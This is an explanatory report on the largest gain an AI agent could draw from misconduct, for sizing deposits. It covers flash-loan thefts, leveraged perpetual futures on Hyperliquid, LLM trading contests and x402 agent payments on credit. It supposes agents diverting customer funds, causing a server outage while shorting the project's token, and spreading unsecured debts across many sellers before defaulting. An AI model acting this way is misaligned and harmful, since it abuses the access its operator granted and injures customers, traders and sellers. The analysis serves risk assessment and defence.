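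Neither attacker chose the most profitable amounts. Qin and colleagues expressed each attack as a set of equations and had a computer search for those amounts. The search took less than 13 milliseconds on average. With the amounts it found, the first attack could have earned about $830,000 and the second about $1.1 million. They tested the flash-loan part of the first result and all of the second on a local copy of the blockchain as it stood just before each attack.

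The better version of the first attack used about 3,900 of the 10,000 borrowed ETH, whereas the attacker had used 6,800. The better version of the second used about 5,000 of the 7,500, compared with about 4,400 in the original. In both cases, the capacity of the other markets limited the attack before the available credit did, as in the two-pool example. Estimates of an agent's largest gain that are based on past thefts should therefore allow for an agent that chooses its amounts better than these attackers did.

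### A $280 million loan for a $4 million theft

A flash loan can be much larger than the amount an attacker steals with it, as in the attack on Makina, an asset-management protocol. On January 20, 2026, the attacker borrowed about $160.6 million from Morpho and $119.4 million from Aave, according to CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis*. The attacker targeted a pool on the exchange Curve where people traded USDC for DUSD, a token that represents shares in a Makina fund. The pool held only about $5.1 million of USDC.

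The attacker used part of the loan to buy DUSD and add money to the pool. It put most of the rest through other Curve pools, whose balances Makina's accounting used to value the fund's investments. The fund's reported value rose by about $16 million, and the share price rose from $1.01 to $1.33. The attacker sold its DUSD at the higher price, undid the other trades and repeated the cycle until the pool ran out of USDC. The attacker took 1,299 ETH, worth about $4.13 million. At the 0.05% rate, Aave's fee on one round of borrowing would have been about $60,000.

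The attacker had borrowed about $68 for every dollar taken. Larger loans have produced both better and worse returns. Saggers and colleagues list a $2.1 billion Aave flash loan that led to a $130 million theft from Cream Finance in 2021, and a $609 million loan that led to a loss of only $5.8 million at Inverse Finance in 2022. In the 2022 attack on Beanstalk, two Aave loans totalling $850 million contributed to a $181 million loss. The funds held in the victim's contracts and the flaw in those contracts are a better guide to the possible gain than the size of the loan.

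### Where a flash loan is no help

An agent can use a flash loan only within a single transaction, so it can't use the money to rent servers, wait for a price to fall or trade on an ordinary stock exchange. It also can't move the loan to another blockchain, because each blockchain processes its transactions separately. It can use the loan to set up a position that outlasts the transaction, as the first bZx attacker did, but then it needs its own money or ordinary credit to repay the flash loan. The purchasing agent from the deposit example could still divert at most $10,000 of its customer's money, because a flash loan doesn't increase the amount the customer has entrusted to it.

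A profitable transaction can also attract competitors. Transactions are often public before they are added to a block, so a bot can copy one, redirect the profit to its own address and pay to go first, a practice known as front-running. A bot seems to have done this to Makina's original attacker, according to the security firm PeckShield, which Protos cites in *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M*. A block builder, a business that assembles transactions into blocks, received 1,023 ETH of the proceeds, and CertiK traced the other 276 to a validator, which helps run the network. AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026) reports that the builder later returned about 920 ETH and kept a 10% bounty.

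Similarly, during the 2023 attacks on Curve, a trader's bot secured $5.4 million before the thieves could take it. The trader gave the money back, according to Fortune (2023). Potential victims can't rely on such rescues, because the bot's owner may keep the money. Attackers can also submit transactions through private channels, where observers don't see them in advance (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*).

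### Defences and their gaps

A common defence is to use a pool's average price over some period instead of its current price. If a trade doubles a price for one 12-second Ethereum block, a 30-minute average rises by only about 0.7%. A distortion that begins and ends within one transaction doesn't affect the average at all, because it lasts no time. Verichains' *Analyzing the $4M Makina Finance Exploit* recommends this method.

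An attacker can still manipulate an average by holding the price up across many blocks, but that requires funding for longer than a flash loan provides, and other traders will profit by selling into the inflated price. Averages also react slowly to real changes. Five minutes after a sudden 30% fall, a 30-minute average has dropped by just 5%. A pool that lends 80% of the quoted value would then lend $76 against collateral that has fallen from $100 to $70. Collecting current prices from many independent sources avoids this lag, but it doesn't help when a token loses its backing and its quoted price stays the same, as with rsETH.

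Delays block flash loans more directly. If a contract makes users wait even one block between a deposit and a withdrawal, a flash borrower can't withdraw before the loan is due. Delays can also protect votes. In some protocols, anyone who holds enough tokens can change the rules, and *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists temporary voting power among the uses of flash loans. A protocol can refuse to count tokens that arrived in the current block, but an attacker can still buy tokens or borrow them in the ordinary way. The wait also inconveniences honest users, such as a liquidator who may be unable to act until the collateral has lost too much value.

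Qin and colleagues also suggest limiting how far one transaction can move a price, and raise the possibility that exchanges could refuse trades funded by flash loans. They concede that none of their proposals is foolproof and that some would seriously hamper normal use. A ban on flash-funded trades would stop the lawful arbitrage that brings prices back together. Circuit breakers, which halt a protocol when activity looks suspicious, also stop honest customers.

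Better prices do not fix mistakes in a contract's own logic, which account for a growing share of losses. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* that Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. In a reentrancy attack, for example, an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Audits find some of these flaws, but Saggers and colleagues note that attackers have robbed well-audited protocols too.

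Defenders can also look for the attacker's contract before it runs. Liu and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to examine newly submitted contracts. In their tests, it caught 92% of malicious contracts and cost about $0.003 per contract. Their reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless contracts, implies that it also flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, a dataset the size of theirs, with 455 malicious and 20,000 harmless contracts, would produce about 420 correct alarms and nearly 970 false ones. That may be good enough to alert a human, but a protocol that shut down at every alarm would be closed much of the time.

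### Whether an attacker's own wealth still matters

After the bZx attacks, Haseeb Qureshi, in *Flash Loans*, described a "penniless attacker" who could, in an instant, borrow a fortune, steal and repay the loan. OpenZeppelin (2020), a smart-contract security firm, welcomed the same feature, writing that "anybody can be a whale", meaning a holder rich enough to move a market. If they are right, whoever sets an agent's required deposit should not be reassured by the agent's small balance.

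Qin and colleagues think flash loans merely speed up attacks on protocols that were already vulnerable. The loan supplies only the capital, so a rich attacker could carry out the same trades with its own money. Atomicity would protect that money just as well, because the attacker could make the transaction cancel itself unless it ended in profit.

This reply is fair for the bZx attacks, which used about $1.8 million and $1.25 million of ether, sums that many crypto holders had. It is much weaker for Makina. Few people have $280 million at hand, anyone who does has little reason to risk prosecution for $4 million, and no ordinary lender would advance that much to an anonymous address. Flash loans let many more people and agents attempt a theft of that kind.

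Sky's *Dai Flash Mint* argues that flash loans will make DeFi safer overall because attackers will find capital-intensive exploits sooner. Early discovery helps if the protocol is still small or the finder reports the flaw, but Sky offers no evidence that either is typical. Still, by Hall and Stieger's figures, flash loans were behind only 18% of the losses from DeFi attacks in the period they studied. They also found that losses exceeded 0.5% of the value lent through flash loans in only one six-month period.

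The claim that wealth no longer matters therefore holds for thefts that an agent can complete in one transaction, with no more capital than flash lenders have available. For these thefts, whoever sets the deposit should assume the agent has the capital, as some theoretical models of attackers do, and estimate how much the vulnerable contract could pay out. A1 and SCONE-bench, two tests of AI agents that write exploits, also give the agent capital in advance. If the agent has to hold a price for several minutes, keep voting tokens overnight or wait for a bet to pay off, its own money and its access to longer loans still limit what it can take.

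## Hyperliquid: leverage through perpetual futures

A perpetual future is a contract without an expiry date that pays the change in an asset's price. It lets an agent hold a leveraged position for days or weeks, whereas a flash loan lasts for one transaction. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (2022) credits the economist Robert Shiller with the idea in 1993 and the exchange BitMEX with the first crypto version in 2016. Hyperliquid offers these contracts on its own blockchain, which publicly records every order, trade and liquidation.

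A trader who expects the price to rise goes long, and one who expects it to fall goes short. If an agent goes long on $40,000 of bitcoin and the price rises by 1%, traders on the short side owe the agent $400; if the price falls by 1%, the agent owes them $400. Neither side has to buy any bitcoin, so nobody lends the agent $40,000. The agent only has to put up a smaller sum, the margin, to show that it can pay its losses. On Hyperliquid, $1,000 of margin can support the full $40,000, which traders call the notional size of the position. That is leverage of 40, compared with a maximum of about 5 from repeated borrowing against ether on Aave.

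### The funding payment

The price of an ordinary futures contract moves toward the spot price, the price of the asset itself, as settlement day approaches. A perpetual future has no settlement day, so exchanges use a funding payment to keep the two prices close. When the contract trades well above the spot price, the longs pay the shorts, which encourages traders to sell. The payment reverses when the contract trades well below the spot price.

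Hyperliquid averages the gap between the two prices over each hour. If P is that gap as a fraction of the spot price, the funding rate is

F = P + clamp(0.01% − P, −0.05%, 0.05%),

where the clamp keeps the second term between −0.05% and 0.05%. F is an eight-hour rate, and traders pay an eighth of it every hour. With no gap, F is 0.01%, and the agent with the $40,000 long position pays 50 cents an hour, or $12 a day. If the contract trades 1% above the spot price, F is 0.95% and the agent pays $47.50 an hour. Hyperliquid caps funding at 4% an hour, which would cost this agent $1,600, more than its entire margin.

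### What happens to $1,000 at 40 times leverage

An exchange can't wait until the margin is gone before it closes a losing position. It therefore sets a maintenance margin, the least a trader must have left. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, this is half the initial margin at the highest leverage the asset allows. For bitcoin it is 1.25% of the position, or about $500 here. If the price falls by a fraction x, the agent reaches the limit when

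1,000 − 40,000x = 0.0125 × 40,000(1 − x),

which gives x of about 1.27%.

| Change in bitcoin's price | Agent's money left | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | $1,400 | The agent is $400 ahead |
| −1% | $600 | The position stays open |
| −1.27% | $494 | Hyperliquid starts selling the position on the open market |
| −1.68% | $328 | A vault takes over the position and the remaining margin |
| −2.5% | $0 | Others bear any further loss |

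If enough buyers respond at the first stage, the agent keeps nearly half its stake. If the price falls too fast for that, the agent loses the full $1,000 and the position passes to the Hyperliquidity Provider (HLP), a vault that any user can deposit money into. HLP's depositors share any profit or loss from selling the position. Hyperliquid expects these takeovers to be profitable on average, because the vault also receives the remaining margin.

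The $1,000 limit on the agent's loss assumes isolated margin, which sets aside a fixed sum for one position. Under cross margin, the default, all the money in the agent's cross-margin account backs all its positions there. Hyperliquid does not pursue the trader for more in either case.

When a trader's account value falls below zero, the exchange takes the shortfall from traders who profited on the other side. According to Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, it ranks those traders by unrealised profit and leverage, then closes the top-ranked traders' positions against the loser's at the previous mark price. The mark price is a median of several prices, which Hyperliquid updates about every three seconds. If bitcoin dropped 5% between two updates, the agent's position would lose $2,000, though the agent had put up only $1,000. The short traders selected would have to settle at the price before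 the drop and forgo their profit from it. Hyperliquid promises that users without open positions will never share such losses, but this doesn't protect HLP's depositors, because the vault itself trades.

*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Hyperliquid, Binance and other large exchanges used this last resort, closing profitable traders' positions, during one of the largest liquidation cascades in crypto derivatives. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) points out that researchers had done little formal work on how well these exchanges withstand high leverage, even though highly leveraged traders provide much of their business.

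### Access, keys and limits

Hyperliquid lets a trader connect an ordinary crypto wallet or log in with an email address. Its terms exclude US residents, citizens and companies, but the exchange enforces this by blocking locations rather than checking identities, according to Datawallet's *Is Hyperliquid Available in the USA?* The Commodity Futures Trading Commission cleared the first US perpetual future in May 2026, and Kraken and Kalshi now offer regulated perpetual futures to US traders. Requests to bring Hyperliquid's energy contracts onshore were still pending when Dune published *Hyperliquid priced WTI while futures were shut*.

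An operator can let an agent trade without giving it full control of an account. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* describes separate keys, also called agent wallets, that a main account can approve to sign trades for it. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, says these keys can place and cancel orders but can't withdraw funds. Any profit therefore stays in the operator's account, though the agent can still lose everything in the account through bad trades.

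The leverage limit depends on the asset and the size of the position. Hyperliquid allows 40 times leverage on bitcoin positions up to $150 million and 20 times above that, according to its *Margin tiers*. For ether, the limit is 25 times up to $100 million and 15 times above that. Many smaller tokens start at 10 times, and the lowest maximum is 3 times. Hyperliquid doesn't limit the size of a trader's position, according to its *Contract specifications*, but a single market order can't exceed $15 million in the most highly leveraged markets or $500,000 in those that allow less than 10 times leverage.

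Hyperliquid also caps open interest, the total size of all outstanding contracts in a market. Its *Error responses* lists refusals for orders that would add to open interest already at the cap, increase it too quickly or trade too far from the outside price. An agent with $1,000 will rarely encounter any of these limits. To hold $150 million of bitcoin at 40 times leverage, it would need $3.75 million of its own money.

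### The ether position of March 2025

A trader who can lose only their margin has an incentive to keep as little of it in the position as possible. On March 12, 2025, a trader acted on this incentive and made the HLP vault bear the cost of closing a large position. CoinGlass' *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* cites figures from the analytics firm Lookonchain showing that the trader deposited $15.23 million in USDC and built a long position of 160,234 ETH, worth $306.85 million.

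The price rose, making the position profitable. Closing it would have meant selling a huge amount at once, which would probably have pushed the price down and reduced the profit. Instead, as Arkham's *Hyperliquid Whale Passes $4M Loss to HLP Vault* (2025) describes, the trader withdrew margin, which brought the liquidation price closer to the market price. When the market price reached that level, HLP took over the rest of the position and lost about $4 million, around 1% of the vault's money, while closing it. The trader had withdrawn $17.09 million in total, for a profit of $1.86 million. Jaupi, in *Whale’s Nine Figure ETH Liquidation Costs Hyperliquid $4 Million*, put the profit at about $1.7 million.

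Squiffs reported in *Hyperliquid Overhauls Margin Mechanism After $4 Million Loss* that Hyperliquid soon changed its margin rules. Under the current rule, described in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, a trader who withdraws margin must keep margin worth at least 10% of the total value of all open positions. For a position of $306.85 million, that is about $30.7 million, twice what this trader deposited. The maximum leverage on ether has fallen from 50 to 25, and to 15 for a position that large.

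### JELLY, two weeks later

On March 26, HLP took over a short position in JELLYJELLY, a token with a small market, after the exchange liquidated the trader who held it. The short was worth about $4 million and had been within Hyperliquid's limits, according to Tiger Brokers' *JELLY Exposes HLP Risk Vulnerability, How Does Hyperliquid Counterattack?*. *Anatomy DEX Exploit Hyperliquid Perp JELLY* (2025) explains that taking over a bad position avoids dumping it on the market but concentrates the risk in the vault.

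At the same time, another wallet, possibly belonging to the same trader, opened a large long position, which drove the token's price up by nearly 500%. A short position loses money without limit as the price rises. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) put HLP's potential loss at $12 million. Auto-deleveraging should have limited the loss, but the part of HLP that held the short shared collateral with the vault's other strategies, so the position still counted as solvent under the exchange's rules.

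Hyperliquid's validators, who run the blockchain, delisted the token and settled the contracts at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened the short. HLP closed out 392 million tokens at a profit of $703,000. The forced settlement caused losses for traders who had gone long, and the Hyper Foundation promised to refund them as if the contracts had settled at $0.037555, according to The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*. On 392 million tokens, the difference between the two settlement prices is about $11 million. As in the rsETH case on Aave, an organisation with an interest in the platform took on a cost that the platform's rules had not assigned to it.

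Hyperliquid then limited the share of HLP's money available to the part that takes over liquidated positions. Its documentation now says that a contract delisted by validator vote settles at the average outside price over the previous hour. An agent planning to profit from a sudden price change therefore may not get the price it sees, and the vault can't rely on a settlement price as favorable as $0.0095.

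### Language models trading with leverage

From October 18 to November 3, 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models traded real money on Hyperliquid. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received $10,000 and traded on numerical market data without human intervention. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances, and its *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* gives four models' balances after nine days.

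| Model | After nine days | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $18,014 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $22,031 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,077 | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | – | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $3,845 | $4,126 |

Together, the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reported a somewhat larger loss for GPT-5, more than 62%. DeepSeek more than doubled its money in nine days and then lost over half of it in the next eight. Swings of this size almost certainly required substantial leverage, because the models traded large coins such as bitcoin and ether, which seldom move that far so quickly.

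Seventeen days is far too short to separate skill from luck. An excellent trader might have an expected yearly profit equal to the standard deviation of its yearly results. Expected profit grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so after 17 days the expected profit is only √(17/365), or about 0.22, of a standard deviation. It would take four years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Leverage doesn't shorten that time, because it multiplies the profit and the standard deviation equally. Alpha Arena also gave each model only one account and one stretch of market history.

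In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed more than 500 agents that users had set up to trade perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's prices from June to August 2026. Most accounts held simulated money, usually $10,000. In a four-day comparison in August, the agents profited on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders. Over a week, 15% of active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail traders. The retail sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, but the agents also lost money in absolute terms.

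The agents used leverage crudely. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been beforehand. Median leverage was 5x in every group, even though the most volatile markets moved nearly six times as much as the calmest. Exchange rules forced 205 positions to close, which were 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of these, 128 came from agents that users had told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible.

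Telling the agents to calculate how far the price was from liquidation did not help. They did the calculation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose the same sizes. Positions opened with the calculation were liquidated more often than those opened without it (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because the agents did it mainly before aggressive trades. Barton and colleagues conclude that operators should put limits in the software that sends orders, not in the prompt. Real trading would probably have gone worse, since the simulation charged no funding, assumed perfect execution and closed losing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would.

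A better model may not solve this. Barton and colleagues tested frontier models on 416 recorded situations and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models in live markets and found that high scores for general ability did not carry over to trading. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), the software built around a model affected results more than the model did. These results don't support raising an estimate of an agent's largest gain merely because it can place leveraged bets. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can move the price, since it doesn't have to forecast anything.

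### Profit from damage to someone else

Suppose an agent maintains servers for a crypto project whose token trades on Hyperliquid. It never handles the project's money, so a deposit based on what it could steal would be zero. But if it could cause an outage that would cut the token's price by 15%, it could profit by shorting the token first. With $20,000 of margin and 5x leverage, it could hold a $100,000 short position and make $15,000. Traders with long positions would pay that money, and the project and its users would suffer the outage.

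If S is what the agent could take directly, N is the notional size of its short position, d is the fractional fall in price and c is the cost of trading, its gain is

G = S + Nd − c.

In this example S is zero. If the agent had a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to be $30,000, ignoring costs. The agent's job determines S and influences d, but N depends on the agent's money and on a market that the customer may never have looked at. If the agent has a trading key without withdrawal rights, the profit goes to the operator's account, so the deposit has to deter the operator.

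The first bZx attacker made most of the profit in a similar way, from a short position in WBTC. Researchers, however, have mainly studied short positions in connection with attacks on whole blockchains. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain security, considers an attacker who holds A tokens, enough to control the network. The attacker borrows another B tokens, sells them at price i, disrupts the network and buys them back at the lower price l. The profit is

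(i − l)(B − A),

because the attacker gains on the borrowed tokens but loses on its own. If A is 1,000, B is 3,000 and the price falls from $100 to $60, the attacker makes $80,000. The attack pays only if the short position is larger than the holding. *A Novel Classification of Attacks on Blockchain Layers* (2024) describes a similar attack on networks in which control depends on staked tokens. A perpetual future makes the short side cheaper, because the attacker needs margin rather than borrowed tokens, but few derivatives markets could absorb a position larger than a controlling stake in a major blockchain. An agent that can do damage through its job needs no such stake. For that agent A is zero, and even a small short position can pay.

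A short position can also weaken a victim's ability to deter an attack. Moroz and colleagues had earlier found conditions under which the threat of a counterattack deters anyone from attacking a blockchain. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that this result fails if the attacker profits from the currency's collapse. The attack is then profitable even if the victim reverses it, and the victim generally has little reason to do so.

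*(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) models an attacker who bets on a fall in ether and then manipulates the market to set off liquidations, which push the price down further. The attacker can lose money if the price doesn't fall, and high leverage increases that risk. At 10 times leverage in a market where 10 is the maximum, a price rise of just under 5% liquidates a short position. An agent that isn't sure when the price will fall therefore has to use less leverage or put up more margin.

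### How large a short position can get

The tokens that one agent could plausibly damage tend to have small markets. A large short order in such a market pushes the contract's price down before the attack begins, which reduces the profit. If the contract stays well below the spot price, the short trader must also pay funding. Open-interest caps can stop the position from growing. When a contract reaches its cap, the exchange rejects any order that would increase open interest until the total falls again, according to GoldRush's *perpsAtOpenInterestCap*. Even a successful short position can earn only what the losing side and the vault can pay. After that, auto-deleveraging first closes the most profitable and highly leveraged positions, which probably include the saboteur's.

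Outside developers can open their own markets on Hyperliquid, with separate caps on the value and number of contracts. Each developer must lock up 500,000 HYPE, the exchange's own token, worth roughly $20 million according to CryptoSlate's *Anyone can now create Hyperliquid perp contracts with $20M*. Validators can destroy some or all of this deposit if the developer endangers the system. This works as a deterrent, but harmed traders receive none of the deposit.

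Hyperliquid is easier to monitor than most exchanges in one respect, because anyone can see which address opened a large short position shortly before an outage. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* notes that outsiders can't fully audit Binance's records. Arkham and Lookonchain tracked the ether trader this way, but they had only an address, not a name. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* argues that DeFi can enforce rules against manipulation only as far as its code and incentives allow. The validators in the JELLY case went further, but only after the price had moved, and they were protecting the exchange's own vault. They would have no comparable reason to help a project whose server failed.

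## x402 and card networks: when an agent's payment includes credit

An agent that never trades can still run up debts by buying things. Some sellers now charge agents per request, perhaps a cent for a weather report, and the seller or a card issuer may have to wait for the money. x402, an open payment protocol that Coinbase wrote, began as a way to pay immediately, but later versions let the seller collect afterwards.

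### One x402 payment

The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that web standards have long included but few sites used. Suppose an agent wants a one-cent weather report. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, set out the steps:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
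3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent from its wallet to that address, usually in USDC, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller, checks the authorisation and submits it.
5. The server sends the report and a confirmation of payment.

The facilitator pays the network fee but, as Cloudflare notes, does not hold the buyer's funds. The agent must already have the money, and it owes nothing afterwards. Any risk falls on the agent, since a dishonest seller could keep the payment and send nothing. An agent with an empty wallet needs someone else to pay, as lenders such as Floe and ClawCredit do.

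A variant called "upto" suits purchases whose price depends on use. The agent signs a maximum, and the seller delivers and then charges for what the agent used. The signature does not lock any money, so an agent with $1 could sign a $1 maximum for each of several sellers at the same time, and the slower ones might collect nothing. Each seller therefore gives unsecured credit up to the signed maximum until it settles the payment.

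### Vouchers against a deposit

Sending every one-cent payment to the blockchain separately is slow, and the fee can be large compared with the price. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) announced a way to combine payments. The agent first deposits money in a smart contract that holds it in escrow for one seller. With each request, the agent signs a voucher for the total it has spent so far. After three one-cent reports, the latest voucher is for three cents and replaces the earlier two. The seller delivers immediately and later redeems vouchers from many buyers in a single transaction.

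The seller collects from money the agent has already deposited, although the announcement describes the voucher as a cumulative "I owe you". According to x402's *Batch Settlement*, the standard deposit is five times the maximum price of a request, or five cents for the weather report. The agent tops up the deposit as it spends, so an agent that uses $5 of reports will have paid in at least $5.

The seller can still lose money by collecting too late, because the agent can withdraw unspent money from escrow after a delay. In the documentation's example, the delay is one day and the seller's software redeems vouchers every minute. But a seller that goes offline for more than a day, or loses its stored vouchers, may find the escrow empty.

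Some developers add a spending cap and an expiry date to each session, the period over which an agent makes repeated purchases. In fluxapay's *Open Deferred Payments (ODP)*, the agent also locks money in a debit wallet that it can't empty immediately. A cap protects the seller only if the money behind it is not also promised elsewhere. If a wallet holding $30 backed sessions with 20 sellers, each capped at $5, the sellers could together claim $100.

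### Deferred payment without a deposit

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, proposed a version of x402 with real credit when it announced the x402 Foundation with Coinbase in September 2025. As Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe it, instead of signing a transfer, the agent signs a commitment to pay. The server checks the signature against a public key in an online directory, matches it to an account and delivers. This stage doesn't use a blockchain. The seller can collect later under a subscription, once a day or in batches, through a bank, a card or stablecoins.

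Cloudflare was already testing something similar with pay per crawl, which lets websites charge the bots that copy their pages. A bot collects pages all day, and the charge goes to its operator's card or bank account in the evening. A bot that copied 20,000 pages at a tenth of a cent each would owe $20 by then. The credit lasts up to a day and depends on the operator having an account with a payment method attached. The proposal for x402 doesn't set a credit limit or specify who loses the $20 if the charge fails. The Defiant compares x402's deferred settlement to credit cards, which fits this version but not vouchers backed by escrow.

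If the operator owes Cloudflare rather than each website, it has a single creditor that could see the whole debt. sip402, a competing project, describes Cloudflare's version as "credit-backed", with the network as merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale and collects the money. That would make Cloudflare the creditor. But this is weak evidence, because sip402 also mentions "a credit balance held by the network", which could mean money paid in advance, and wrongly claims that nobody else had built an on-chain version of batch settlement.

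Cloudflare's later Monetization Gateway lets its customers charge for web pages, data and software tools. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper said in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that payments would settle in stablecoins at launch, so the product did not start with a daily card bill.

### Cards and approved budgets

When an agent pays $100 by credit card, the bank that issued the card pays the merchant, usually within a few days. The cardholder, normally the operator, pays the bank after the monthly statement. With a 30-day billing cycle and three weeks to pay, the bank may wait about seven weeks to be paid. It can lend up to the card's credit limit and bears the loss if the operator never pays. The merchant already has the money by then, but may have to return it if the cardholder disputes the purchase. A debit card draws on money the operator already has, so it normally involves no credit.

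Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for small, frequent purchases by agents, in June 2026 and demonstrated it in October in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which the owner of a snack-bar business gives her agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The agent uses the money to buy advertising, images, music and a script. The payments run on x402. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that x402 can work with credit cards, debit cards or stablecoins.

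The $400 budget limits spending, whether or not the money is borrowed. The owner could owe the bank $400 if the agent uses a credit card, but she owes nothing if it uses a debit card or stablecoins the business already holds. In both cases the limit applies to all sellers together, so adding sellers doesn't let the agent spend more.

In its launch release, Mastercard (2026) says that every agent has a credential that identifies it to others, and that organisations set spending limits, which software enforces. Before an agent shows this credential to a seller, a bank has normally checked the operator's identity when opening the account or issuing the card. Mastercard also promises "guaranteed" settlement across cards, accounts and stablecoins, so sellers would not have to judge whether an agent can pay. It doesn't explain who would cover a failed stablecoin payment.

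Nevermined, which makes payment software for agents, has an x402 extension that accepts Visa's agent tokens as well as cards through Stripe and Braintree. The operator authorises the agent to spend up to a set amount for a set time, say $50 over a week. When the agent's balance with a seller runs out, the software charges the card to refill it. Nevermined calls this balance "credits", but they are prepaid, and any borrowing is from the card issuer. Visa requires an extra step that ties each new authorisation to a device, so the cardholder can intervene at the start of each budget but not at each purchase. Many shoppers may want more control than this, as Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that many are wary of giving bots the final say.

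Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched a separate system, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026. According to Binance, it groups the payments in an agent's session and settles them in bulk. As with x402, grouping payments creates unsecured credit only if the agent has not locked up the money first.

### A thousand small debts

A seller that lets each customer run up a few dollars may reasonably think it is taking little risk. Suppose an agent buys one-cent calls (single requests to a paid service) from 1,000 sellers. Each seller settles once a day, allows $5 of unpaid use and asks for no deposit. The agent makes 500 calls to each, or 500,000 in all, which is about six per second over a day. By the evening it owes

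1,000 × $5 = $5,000,

although no seller sees more than $5 of the debt.

More generally, if seller i allows a debt of Lᵢ, the agent spends rᵢ a day there and the seller settles every T days, the agent's largest total debt is

U = Σ min(Lᵢ, rᵢT).

An agent that spends $1 a day with each of the 1,000 sellers owes at most $1,000 under daily settlement. Under weekly settlement, it would reach every seller's $5 limit within the week and owe $5,000. Settling more often therefore reduces the total owed, but only when the agent spends slowly. An agent that intends to default can spend up to the limit with every seller on the first day.

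A deposit can falsely reassure sellers in the same way. Suppose the agent shows all 1,000 sellers the same $100 deposit. Each seller is risking $5 and sees a deposit 20 times larger, but if the agent defaults on everyone, the deposit covers only 10 cents per seller. Separate $5 deposits would cover the whole debt, but the agent would no longer be getting unsecured credit. A shared record of claims would also help, because a seller could then refuse credit once the deposit was fully committed. Card issuers already have such a record for their own cards, since they approve purchases from all merchants against one limit. Cloudflare could keep one too if it were the sole creditor.

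The credit limits also have to apply to the operator, or at least to an account that is hard to replace. If 1,000 sellers each gave $5 of credit to every new wallet address, an operator with ten addresses could owe $50,000. Matching each signature to an account with a card or bank attached, as Cloudflare does for pay per crawl, makes it harder to get more credit by adding addresses.

The agent can't withdraw this $5,000 as cash, because it has borrowed services. If it needed the calls anyway and had the money to pay, defaulting saves it the full $5,000. If it only wanted something to resell, and buyers would pay a fifth of the original price, it gains $1,000. The sellers' losses depend on what they sell. An extra copy of a weather report costs almost nothing to supply, whereas a seller of computing time has to pay for hardware and electricity.

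### How much x402 traffic is real

Counts of x402 payments greatly overstate how much agents buy. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. These totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. Solana, another blockchain, had up to 49.5 million more, worth $9.0 million.

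Ling and colleagues grouped wallets on Base mainly by where their money came from, then checked whether each payment left its group.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

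They call only the first category fictitious. Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets in a campaign that ended in November 2025. The second category is harder to judge, because a company that manages wallets for many real customers can look much like an operator paying itself. In one case, a single source funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one address. About 98% of the money then went back to the source.

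Such traffic is cheap to produce because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. They could trace only $187,861 paid to services in Coinbase's public catalogue by payers with no identified link to those services. Some real purchases surely went to unlisted sellers, so they put genuine trade between that figure and $20.3 million, the value of everything they could not show to be fictitious. In their survey, Allen and colleagues similarly conclude that crypto is still little used for payments, and they call for measured evidence that it serves agents better than the alternatives.

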